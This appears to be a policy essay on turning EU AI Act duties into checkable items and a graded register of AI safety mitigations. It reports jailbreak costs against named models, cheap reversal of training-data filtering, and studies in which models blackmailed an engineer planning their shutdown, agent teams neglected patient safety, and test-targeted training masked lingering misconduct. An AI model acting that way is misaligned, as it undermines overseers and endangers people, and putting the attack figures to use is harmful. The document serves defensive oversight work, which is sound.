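Finally, policymakers can assign a requirement to the wrong company. A firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model cannot document that model's training data, because only the supplier has it. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) explains how the EU's AI Act divides this work. The supplier of a general-purpose model publishes a summary of its training data, and the downstream firm relies on that summary. The downstream firm documents only what it controls, such as the examples it used for fine-tuning and any documents that the product searches for answers. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that an earlier version of their paper got this division wrong. Since even specialists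 can misread it, a checklist should state which company must document what.

Some vagueness in law is deliberate, since a broad principle leaves room for better methods. But a developer can't tick off a principle.

### The parts of an item

Besides an action, an actor, a moment and evidence, a usable item needs an acceptance criterion and a rule for exceptions.

| Part | What it settles | What tends to happen without it |
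|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who does the work | Everyone assumes that someone else did it |
| Moment | The event or date by which they do it | The team puts it off until after launch |
| Action | What they do | Each developer invents a different version |
| Acceptance criterion | The stated test that the item passes or fails | Any effort counts as enough |
| Evidence kept | What record shows that it happened | An inspector has only the developer's word |
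| Permitted exception | Who may waive the item, why and for how long | People break the rule quietly and tick the box |

Rewriting P9's rule in this form starts with deciding what harm it should prevent. The employer probably wanted to keep malicious code and known security holes out of its products, but "untrusted" could equally cover a library with an unsuitable licence. Suppose the rule is meant to keep out malicious code and security holes.

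The item then has to replace "untrusted" with facts that a developer can look up. A library might be acceptable if it comes from the programming language's official package registry, has had a release in the past 12 months, and passes a scan for serious flaws listed in a public database of known vulnerabilities. The 12-month limit is a judgement, and some finished libraries rarely need a new release, which is one reason to allow exceptions.

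The person who wants the library is the first to know it is coming, so they should run the scan before the code enters the product. The check has to apply to updates too, because a later version may have flaws that the first one lacked.

The scanner already produces a report, and saving it takes seconds. The developer should also lock the exact version in the project's settings, so that an inspector can confirm that the product contains the version the developer scanned.

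Sometimes the only library that does a job will fail the check. If the rule has no exception, the team will either abandon the feature or ignore the rule. The finished item could read:

> Before adding an outside library or changing its version, the developer scans that exact version for known vulnerabilities. The library passes if it comes from the official registry, has had a release in the past 12 months, and has no known vulnerability rated high or critical. The developer saves the scan report with the code change. If the library fails, a colleague may approve it for up to 90 days, recording the reason and how the team will limit any damage.

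This version is much longer than the original, and it would not block a library whose maintainer turned malicious very recently. But two developers checking the same library would reach the same answer, and an inspector could check their work in a few minutes.

### Turning "appropriate" into a number

"Untrusted" was fairly easy to replace with facts about registries and release dates. Article 15 of the AI Act is harder to make specific. It requires high-risk systems to have "appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", where robustness includes withstanding attempts to make a product misbehave, but no database lists the appropriate level for a chatbot that gives financial advice.

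Paul and Nandy built a system that turns Articles 8 to 15, along with the Act's requirement to mark AI-generated content, into 43 acceptance criteria. Software checks them automatically before each release and while the product is running. Each check either passes or fails, and leaves a record of the article it relates to. The criteria fall into six modules:

| Module | Criteria | Example of a check |
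|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | The model supplier's training-data summary exists and a computer can read it |
| Output monitoring | 5 | Advice does not vary with the customer's implied age, income, region or gender |
| Oversight hooks | 7 | The product waits for a person's approval before an irreversible action |
| Robustness testing | 9 | The product withstands a large enough share of attacks |
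| Risk registry | 8 | A change to the documents it searches triggers a new check |
| Audit logging | 7 | Nobody can alter the records without leaving a trace |

The oversight module turns a general phrase into several instructions. The Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, but nobody can read every step of software that acts in under two seconds. So Paul and Nandy sort actions by their consequences. An irreversible action needs approval before it goes ahead. A reversible one with moderate risk goes ahead, and a person reviews it by a deadline. People review a random sample of the rest.

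For robustness, Paul and Nandy don't pretend that the Act contains a number. They make the firm declare one and show how it got there:

required pass rate = the larger of (floor) and (documented level − tolerated drop)

The documented level is the robustness the provider claims in its technical documentation. The tolerated drop is how far the firm will let performance fall below that level. The floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or from an official standard once one exists.

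Suppose a firm claims in its documentation that its chatbot withstands 95% of attacks, the firm tolerates a drop of three percentage points, and the floor is 90%. The chatbot must then withstand at least 92%. If the firm had claimed only 91%, subtracting three points would give 88%, so the 90% floor would apply.

The firm has to record all three numbers and their sources, so an assessor who finds the tolerated drop too generous can challenge it. This is better than a constant buried in a script. But the formula also gives firms a reason to claim less, since the firm in the example could lower its bar from 92% to 90% by doing so. A firm that has never tested its product has no basis for claiming any level. The floor therefore matters most, and a public body that wants comparable results should set it rather than let each firm pick a benchmark.

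### What a clean test result can show

An acceptance criterion also has to state how many tests to run. Suppose a firm tries 300 times to make its chatbot reveal another patient's appointment, and the chatbot never does. If the chatbot leaked 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 4.9%, and the chance would be even lower at a higher leak rate. The firm can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%.

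For any number of clean trials, dividing three by that number gives roughly the same limit.

| Independent trials with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether 1% is good enough depends on how many people use the product. One of the chatbots that Paul and Nandy studied answers 12,000 queries a day, so an error rate of 1% on ordinary questions would mean 120 wrong answers daily.

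The calculation assumes the trials are independent, but 300 rewordings of one trick are closer to a single trial. The result also holds only for cases like those tested, so 300 attempts in English are little evidence about attempts in Polish. Attackers make the result less reliable still, because they don't choose their attempts at random. They keep looking for one that works and share it when they find it.

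If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the plausible rate rises to about 1.6%. If the developer then fixes that leak and reruns the same 300 attempts, and none succeeds, the 1% figure still doesn't apply, because the developer has adjusted the product to those cases. An item should therefore require new cases after a fix.

Chance also affects pass rates. A product that withstands 184 of 200 attacks scores 92%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 95%. The item has to state whether the score or the lower end of that range must clear the threshold.

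Even a criterion written for a computer can leave this kind of question open. In Paul and Nandy's first case study, staff reviewed 50 of the 12,000 daily answers. The tool flagged this as far too few to detect "a 5% quality deviation at 95% confidence". If that means seeing at least one bad answer when 5% of them are bad, 59 reviews a day would be enough, and the team was only slightly short. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, the team needed about 370. An item could avoid the ambiguity by stating the number of reviews.

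### When the product changes after the check

Paul and Nandy give the example of a chatbot that helps to assess whether people are creditworthy. It uses retrieval, meaning it searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model. The firm checks the chatbot at launch. Three weeks later someone rebuilds the collection with updated documents, and the rate at which the chatbot makes things up rises from 4% to 9%. Article 43 of the Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". The model itself has not changed, so nobody reassesses the product.

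Their answer is to make certain changes trigger a new check, whether or not a lawyer would call them substantial. The system watches for five:

- a shift in the overall pattern of the product's answers over 24 hours;
- a change in the documents it searches;
- an edit to its standing instructions;
- a change to the small add-on files that adapt the model;
- a new ability, which it looks for with monthly tests.

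The least serious signals trigger an automatic robustness test within four hours. For more serious signals, a person also reviews the risks within 48 hours. A new ability triggers a full reassessment.

The system detects changes to a document collection by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Even correcting a comma changes the hash, so this method will rarely miss a change but will raise many alarms about harmless ones. It works only if the first response to an alarm takes little effort. A small firm could have every change trigger a fixed set of test questions, and call in a person only if the score falls.

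That set needs to be big enough to distinguish a real decline from chance. If the error rate rises from 4% to 9%, wrong answers on a 500-question set go from about 20 to 45, which is hard to attribute to chance. On a 50-question set, they go from two to four or five, and a product with a true error rate of 9% would still get two or fewer wrong in about one run out of six. Fifty test requests are enough for a two-person firm to catch gross failures before launch, but they may miss a gradual decline.

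### Two trials of the method

Paul and Nandy tried their system on two products in use at companies and compared it with a manual audit, in which lawyers and engineers reviewed each product against the Act.

The first product was a chatbot that searched 84,000 documents to give advice in a regulated field. The system found all eight problems that the auditors confirmed. In one, a real case of the retrieval example, the company rebuilt the document collection weekly without reassessment, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1% over six weeks. Nobody had tested the chatbot against attacks. When Paul and Nandy tried 200, 23% got it to reveal its hidden instructions and 8% got it to give prohibited advice. They report that both results missed the required level but don't say what that level was, even though their paper is about declaring thresholds.

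The second product generated 3,500 pieces of marketing copy a day. The system again matched the auditors, who had found four problems, including the lack of a machine-readable mark showing that the text was AI-generated.

Auditing the chatbot took 72 hours by hand and 18 with the system. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing failures the system had flagged. This is a sensible division of labour, since the software gathers the evidence and people decide what it means. The other four hours leave little time for writing the checks or choosing the attacks, so a firm starting from nothing should expect the audit to take longer.

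Two products are a very small sample, and Paul and Nandy call for trials in healthcare, law enforcement and education. They also built the system they tested. They don't say whether they settled the 43 criteria before seeing the auditors' findings, or how many false alarms the system raised. A perfect match shows only that the software agreed with the auditors, and both could have missed the same danger. The trial did not measure whether either product harmed fewer people afterwards.

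### Whether the Act's duties apply yet

Paul and Nandy wrote their paper for a deadline of 2 August 2026, when they expected the Act's high-risk duties to take full effect. The law has since changed. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties, so they do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

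| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and sorting job applications | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products with safety laws of their own, listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Paul and Nandy count three of the problems they found in the trials as violations that could lead to penalties. Because of the postponement, only one of them, the unmarked marketing copy, breaches a rule already in force. That rule has applied to new products since 2 August 2026 and to those already on the market since 2 December. The other two, the chatbot's lack of human oversight and of continuous risk management, fall under duties that don't start until December 2027.

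The European Union attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. These standards are supposed to make the Act's broad requirements specific, and a firm that follows them is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one standard so far, on quality management. So there is still no official standard that could supply the floor in Paul and Nandy's formula.

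The amended law also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A credit chatbot launched in November 2027 might therefore stay outside the rules for years, even as its documents change every week. An item with a stated trigger would settle questions such as whether new documents ever amount to a significant change in design.

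Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. People who think it demands the right things can still agree with her that a later date doesn't clarify what "appropriate" means.

### Advice that repeats the law

Firms preparing for the EU AI Act can use online compliance checkers, where they answer questions about a product and get a report on which parts of the Act apply to it. One of the most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 checkers. They invented six cases, from software that reads employees' emotions to an email spam filter, and ran each one through the eight checkers that use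 questionnaires, producing 48 reports.

They then found 220 sentences containing words such as "must", "should" or "need". Of these, 168 gave the reader no instruction. A typical one read, "You need to follow these transparency obligations", and cited the article. A checklist item on the same subject might require the product lead, before launch, to put a notice above the chat box telling customers they are talking to a machine, and to keep a screenshot.

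Only four of the eight checkers worked out whether the user was a system's provider or a firm deploying someone else's system, although providers and deployers have different duties. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained hedging words such as "may" or "likely". Some of this hedging is justified, since a questionnaire can't collect every relevant fact. Tao and colleagues suggest that a better report would include its current conclusion, the missing fact, and how the conclusion would change once the user supplied that fact. The same advice would improve any checklist item that begins "where applicable".

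Ten of the 12 checkers covered the rules for deciding whether a system is prohibited or high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which set out most of the work required: risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight and robustness. A few questions can be enough to categorize a product, but checking whether a firm manages its data properly takes evidence.

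One of the eight questionnaires comes from the European Commission, which has every incentive to explain its own law. Tao and colleagues rate it among the three strongest overall, yet 83% of its sentences were hedged, and its reports listed duties without giving any instructions. The Commission could fairly reply that its tool exists to tell people which duties apply, and the questionnaires did much better when Tao and colleagues counted statements of duties as useful guidance. But a small firm that reads such a report still has to work out what to do, and Tao and colleagues warn that it may wrongly believe it complies.

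### Precise items are easier to game

A more exact item is easier for a developer to satisfy without making the product safer. Paul and Nandy's bias test, for example, sends the chatbot the same request many times, changing only a detail that hints at the customer's age, income, region or gender. It then measures eight features of the answers, such as how strongly they recommend something and how often they mention risk. The product passes if none of the eight differs significantly between groups.

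But small tests rarely find significant differences, even when the differences are real. In the case study, 500 queries showed bias in three of the eight features. A developer who wanted to pass could send only 20 queries. The item would need to set a minimum number of queries and a maximum acceptable difference, which would make it even longer.

Published attacks have a similar weakness. If the robustness item lists 200 of them, a developer can block those 200 and little else. The public body could keep some attacks secret, but it would then have to write and guard them, and replace them once developers have seen them. Tao and colleagues describe a cruder trick, in which people can leave out facts or reword their description of a product until a checker gives the answer they want.

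A checklist item can also mislead a developer who has no wish to cheat. The safety filter on the marketing product blocked 99.2% of plainly harmful output, so it would have passed an item that required 99%. It also let through 34% of claims that were technically true but deceptive, which are probably the more serious problem in advertising copy.

An item can also replace narrow measurements with a second AI model that reads the product's answers and judges whether they meet a broader standard. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested four small models in this role on 49 annotated cases. They agreed with the annotations 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions cut agreement by as much as 25 percentage points. Larger models may well do better than these, which ran on a laptop, but an item that relies on an AI judge should still require the developer to compare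 a sample of its verdicts with a person's.

Paul and Nandy acknowledge the danger of "misplaced confidence" in a passing result. Their main protection is to record every threshold and proxy measure so that others can dispute them, which helps only if someone competent reads the record. It also matters how closely the measurement matches the harm. Encrypting a file protects it if someone intercepts it in transit, so a developer can hardly pass that item without providing the intended protection. Eight features of a chatbot's prose are a loose proxy for fair treatment, so an item that requires measuring them should also require a person to read some of the answers.

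## Linking each item to the mitigations that work now

A precise item can also go out of date. A checklist from the 1990s might reasonably have told developers to protect stored passwords with MD5. A developer who followed it today would tick the box and leave customers' passwords exposed, because MD5 is now broken. The item's purpose, to stop a thief who copies the password file from reading the passwords, would still be sound.

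Policymakers can keep each item's objective, the result it requires, in the checklist and put the method in a separate mitigation register. The method is the mitigation that the public body currently accepts as a way to reach that result. Each checklist item links to its register entry, which records the mitigation, the evidence for it, and the date it was last checked. When a method stops working, the public body updates the entry without changing the checklist item.

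| Objective, in the checklist | Method, in the register |
|---|---|
| A thief who copies the password file can't read the passwords | A named algorithm for scrambling passwords |
| No patient can see another patient's appointments | Limit each session to the signed-in patient's records |
| Nobody can get the model's help with a biological weapon | Filter what goes into and comes out of the model |
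| Someone who downloads the model can't cheaply restore its dangerous knowledge | Remove hazardous material from the training data |

The method for the clinic's appointments may last for decades, while the filters have already changed a great deal in a year. The item "Filter the training data" on the model list for frontier developers is a method, and the last row gives its objective.

The objective still needs a criterion for judging whether a developer has met it. One option is the Minimal Standard for Safeguards from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the standard, which defines the attacks that a frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI based it on defences that some developers already use, so a company can't easily argue that the objective is unachievable. FAR.AI also plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences improve.

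A two-person firm should see the item, one accepted method underneath, and a link to instructions, without having to read a register. The evidence in the register is for the people who maintain the list and for developers who want to use a different method.

### 831 mitigations and no test results

The people compiling a register could start from an existing catalogue. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) sorts 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025 into a taxonomy. The team, most of whom work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or the University of Queensland, chose widely discussed documents from governments, standards bodies and researchers, then looked for more in the references and among the works of prominent authors. People did the final extraction because the AI assistants the team tried sometimes invented,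 merged or missed mitigations.

The team first grouped the mitigations from four documents. They tried sorting them in several ways, including by the risk a mitigation addresses and by who carries it out. The best fit combined the stages of an AI system's life with a distinction between technical and human measures. They then tested the categories on further documents and revised them three times, ending with four categories and 23 subcategories.

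| Category | Mitigations | Most common subcategory | Least common subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125) | Protections against conflicts of interest (8) |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model safety engineering (38) | Model alignment (9) |
| Operational processes | 295 | Testing and auditing (127) | Staged deployment (8) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Risk disclosure (44) | Outside access to systems, and users' rights (19 each) |
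| Fitted nowhere | 16 | | |

These counts don't show which mitigations work. Saeri and colleagues state that the taxonomy does not evaluate how effective the mitigations are, what they cost, or how they affect one another. Two long documents, from NIST and the British government, supply 373 of the 831 entries (45%), and another of the 13 documents is a California bill that never became law. Model alignment, which means getting a model to act on human values and intentions, has only nine entries, although the team considers it fundamentally important.

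Many of the mitigations also don't specify a risk. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the MIT AI Risk Initiative's earlier account of the project, warns that an organisation could claim that almost anything that identifies or reduces a risk is "risk management". The 125 entries under that heading range from applying a formal hazard-analysis technique to updating the checks a company makes before buying AI software.

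The taxonomy is still useful as an index. An editor could go through its 23 subcategories to see which kinds of mitigation are missing from the register, then look for evidence on each.

For some objectives, there won't be much evidence about which mitigations work. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field, and they keep an online list of unresolved problems. A register should likewise mark some objectives "no accepted method". Listing whatever most documents recommend would suggest to developers that they had solved a problem that nobody has solved.

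### What goes into an entry

A register entry needs eight fields. The example below uses figures from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes the filters the company runs on its Claude models. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on many different requests.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective served | Nobody can get the model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
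| Method | A cheap check on every exchange, then a stronger filter on the suspicious ones |
| Systems tested | Named Claude models |
| Measured effect | No universal jailbreak found in 1,700 hours of attempts |
| Known failures | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts (details restricted) |
| Cost | About 1% more computing, and refusal of 0.05% of harmless requests |
| Date checked | December 2026 |
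| Expiry date | June 2027 |

The expiry date is a judgement and should vary with the method. Six months seems reasonable for a filter that people attack every day, while a way of restricting database access could go several years between checks. If nobody rechecks an entry by its expiry date, it lapses. Without this rule, developers could keep relying on a method because the editors had forgotten about it.

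The cost field should include any loss of usefulness to users. A filter that blocked every biology question would score perfectly on the measured effect, but it would also stop a medical student from using the system to study biology.

### Grading the evidence

Each entry also needs a grade, so that a reader can tell a promising idea from a proven one. Four grades would be enough:

1. **Expert opinion.** Knowledgeable people think the method should work.
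2. **Developer's own test.** The people who built the method measured its effect.
3. **Independent test.** Someone with no stake in the result measured it.
4. **Results in use.** Records from real products show that the harm became rarer or less severe.

The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the strength of the method. If an independent test shows that a method barely works, its entry should have a high grade and a poor measured effect.

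Editors should also grade each claim separately. Anthropic's figure for harmless requests comes from a month of real traffic, so it counts as a result in use. But it measures only the safeguard's burden on harmless requests. It doesn't show how many dangerous requests got through, and the company can't count the ones that nobody noticed.

Five current mitigations, graded on whether they achieve their objectives, come out like this:

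| Mitigation | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Filter inputs and outputs | Developer's own test, with independent tests of whole sets of safeguards |
| Remove hazardous material from training data | Independent test |
| Train the model on the reasons for good conduct | Developer's own test |
| Have outsiders test the model before release | Expert opinion that it prevents harm, and independent evidence that it finds faults |
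| Name a safety lead in teams of AI agents | Developer's own test |

None of the five has reached the top grade, which makes them a weak foundation for a list of rules. But the grades fairly reflect the state of the field, and developers have to choose something in the meantime.

### Filtering inputs and outputs

Anthropic trained its first filters on artificial examples that followed a "constitution", a written account of what the model may and may not help with. *Exstill* (2026) reports that, in the company's test on 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

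The newer version uses much less computation because most conversations get only a quick internal check, which reuses calculations the model has already made to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on this version, reports that the internal check and a separate filter make more independent errors than two separate filters do. This matters because two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their errors were unrelated, but still 10% if they always missed the same attacks. The paper also found that the internal check flagged more harmless scientific questions than a separate filter did, so researchers may bear more of the inconvenience.

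FAR.AI supplied the independent evidence in July 2026. It ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
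| Claude Fable 5 | None found below $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found below $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across every field tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone |

This is good evidence that safeguards can work and that companies differ enormously. It is weaker evidence for filters in particular, because FAR.AI tested each model with all its protections in place, including its training to refuse. The prices are also based on an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

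A small developer can't install Anthropic's filters on another company's model, but it could run a filter that anyone can download. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one whose constitution covers the behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to allow, such as journalism and support for victims. The filter would need its own register entry, because results for a filter on Claude are not evidence about a different filter on a different model.

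### Training a model on the reasons for good conduct

Some of the most useful evidence for anyone writing a register comes from an experiment in which a method worked on the test but apparently nowhere else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to stop Anthropic's models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, each of which gave the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, took the unethical option 22% of the time on average across three kinds of dilemma.

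The researchers first generated about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well and trained it on them, but misconduct fell only to 15%. When they changed the examples so that the model also explained its ethical reasoning, misconduct fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

A checklist item that required a rate below 2% on these dilemmas would have counted that as a success. But training on cases like the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits, which looked for misconduct in other situations. The developer could truthfully tick the box and pass an inspection of its records without having improved the model's behavior in those situations.

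The test would also have become less useful. Before the training, the developer could tell from the 22% rate that something was wrong with the model. Afterwards, the test no longer showed this, though much of the problem remained. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason, though they think it is sensible for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released publicly, shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

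The researchers got better results by training Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. These conversations hardly resemble the test, where the model itself is tempted to misbehave. Yet 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of them cut misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The resulting model also did better on an older version of the company's broad alignment audit.

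Even then, a checklist entry needs more than the method's name. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%. An entry reading "train the model on ethical advice" would therefore cover both a version that almost eliminates misconduct on this test and one that barely helps.

Policymakers could protect a register from this problem in three ways:

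- **Use a second test.** Accept a method only if it also improves results on a test that nobody used while developing it.
- **Ask about the training data.** Require developers to declare whether they trained the model on cases resembling the item's test. If they did, the result on that test shouldn't count.
- **Describe the method fully.** Include the steps that make a large difference to the result, such as the rewriting of the answers.

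The second test is the most important of these. For now, the whole approach is still graded as a developer's own test, because Anthropic built the method, the models and the audits. Kutasov and colleagues also say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

### Testing by outsiders

Outside testing improves safety only if someone fixes the faults it finds. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models it tested, all of kinds with known defences. The companies could have blocked them with techniques their competitors were using. This suggests that testing before release would have been worthwhile, though FAR.AI did not track what the companies changed afterwards.

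Britain's AI Security Institute has a longer record, with two years of testing behind its Frontier AI Trends Report, according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Over that period, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

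The Institute was working with the companies during this time, so its testing may have helped. But the companies were also improving their safeguards for their own reasons, and nobody has compared similar models with and without outside testing. The claim that testing prevents harm therefore rests mainly on expert opinion, such as the survey by Uuk and colleagues. A register could provide better evidence with fairly little effort if each developer recorded in it how many of the testers' findings it fixed before release and whether the same faults turned up later.

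### A safety lead for teams of AI agents

Developers increasingly divide a job among several AI agents, and a model that behaves responsibly alone may not do so in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this with teams of nine agents, one managing and eight writing code. In one task, the agents had to build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

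No program could both catch 95% of the sepsis cases and stay within budget. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and sending the other 73 home cost $500 each, so the average cost was at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide whether to miss patients or overspend.

Teams of agents made the more dangerous choice more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by a team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's program. For the two weakest models, the gap was five points or less.

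Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that someone else will act. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the code and were less likely to run the finished program on real data or to fix dangers they saw. These differences statistically explained about 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task.

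The researchers then tried several remedies. The figures below are for the sepsis task, averaged across the models:

| Change to the team | Extra share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Manager writes a safety document first | 15 percentage points |
| One agent becomes safety lead | 26 points |
| Both | 32 points |

The safety lead had responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it. Having agents review one another's work, which many people would try first, did not reliably help, and neither did group chats. A checklist item that only required "peer review" among agents could therefore be easy to satisfy and do very little.

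The results depended heavily on the model and the task. Adding only a safety lead had uneven effects on two of the five models. In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the *smallest* gap between team and single agent, at three points. Adding both a lead and a document brought most models close to the single-agent level, but one still fell eight points short.

All five models came from Anthropic, and two of the four researchers work there, so this counts as a developer's own test. The entry's "systems tested" field should name the models, and a team using a different model should run its own comparison before relying on the result. The method takes little effort to try, which is a reasonable argument for listing it early.

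### One entry, from listing to downgrade

No public body keeps a register like this, but the research on filtering training data shows how an entry might have changed over 15 months. The objective, taken from the first table, is that someone who downloads a model can't easily restore its dangerous knowledge. This matters most for models whose weights are public.

The entry could have begun in August 2025 with *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. More than 90% of the documents passed a quick keyword search. In one version, a small AI model then judged some of the others. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

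The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics, and the ignorance seemed to last. It held up through 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone gave it the text, so they recommended combining filtering with other defences.

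An editor could fairly have accepted the method for this objective, at the grade given to a developer's own test. Several large companies had also mentioned filtering their data, but O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result, so those statements would not have raised the grade.

The entry would have been due for a check by August 2026. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review from that month, cites both successes and limitations, and treats it as an open question whether models can learn dangerous abilities from harmless-looking data. That is a reason to keep the entry and add a note.

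The reason to downgrade it is an October paper by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tested filtering on models that work with proteins instead of text. Removing data about viruses made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their other abilities largely intact, but restoring what the largest model had lost took less than $80 of computing time.

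Maiwald and colleagues also calculated that undoing the filtering in the language model from the 2025 result would cost less than $100. The same barrier had sounded formidable when described as "ten thousand steps". A register should therefore state effects in units that matter to an attacker, such as money, time and skill.

| | Entry in September 2025 | Entry in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Grade** | Developer's own test | Independent test |
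| **Measured effect** | Lasts through 10,000 steps of retraining | Costs under $100 to undo, for someone with the skill and suitable data |
| **Models that anyone can download** | Accepted | Accepted only alongside another mitigation |
| **Models on the company's own servers** | Accepted as one of several protections | No change |

The grade went up while the verdict got worse. The rule itself would not have changed by a word.

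The downgrade is open to dispute. The price excludes finding suitable data. It also rose with model size, roughly three- to sixfold between the two largest models, so filtering could be a more serious obstacle in models much larger than these. The tests measured knowledge and prediction, not anyone's ability to make a weapon. The UK AI Security Institute had staff on both research teams, so the second study is not fully independent of the first.

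A developer that had relied on the old entry to publish its weights in early 2026 could not take them back. For irreversible actions, requiring an independent test before accepting a method would be safer. But if no accepted combination of mitigations meets the objective, the developer of a dangerous model can't publish its weights, and researchers lose the chance to study them. That is a good reason to apply the item only to models that reach a dangerous level of ability.

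### Whether a list of methods holds back better ones

Developers who follow an official list have less reason to look for better methods, because an inspector will accept a listed method without argument, while questions about a new one will cause delay. Anthropic, for example, began using the first version of its filters in May 2025, and by January 2026 it had described a version that needed about 1% more computing instead of 23.7%. A rule that named the first version could have kept companies using it and paying for the extra computing.

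The remedy is to let developers use any method they can show meets the objective. They would run the test used for the listed method, provide evidence of at least the same grade, and pass a second test they hadn't trained on. A two-person firm would probably just use the listed method, but a frontier developer has the staff to make the case for another one. A successful alternative could then get its own entry.

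The standard of proof has to be fairly strict, or methods will be accepted as equivalent because they are cheaper. *DETER* (2026) presents a method that actively suppresses a subject during training and could rival data filtering. In its largest model, restoring the suppressed knowledge took about 20 times as much text as restoring knowledge removed by filtering. But that model had only about a billion parameters, the test used ordinary medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and the amount of text needed was small in both cases. An editor of the checklist should welcome the result but wait for more evidence before accepting the method.

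### Whether a public register helps attackers

A register that lists the known failures of every safeguard could help attackers defeat them, but only some of its fields create this risk. Attackers gain little from learning that a company uses filters or that filters sometimes fail, but they could gain a lot from the exact wording that got past one.

The public entry should therefore include the objective, general method, size of the effect, grade and dates. The details of successful attacks, the questions in any secret test and the settings of particular filters should go only to the developers who need them and to reviewers the public body has vetted. Researchers already withhold sensitive material. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks, and Maiwald and colleagues did not release their models, the data they had removed or the code for retraining.

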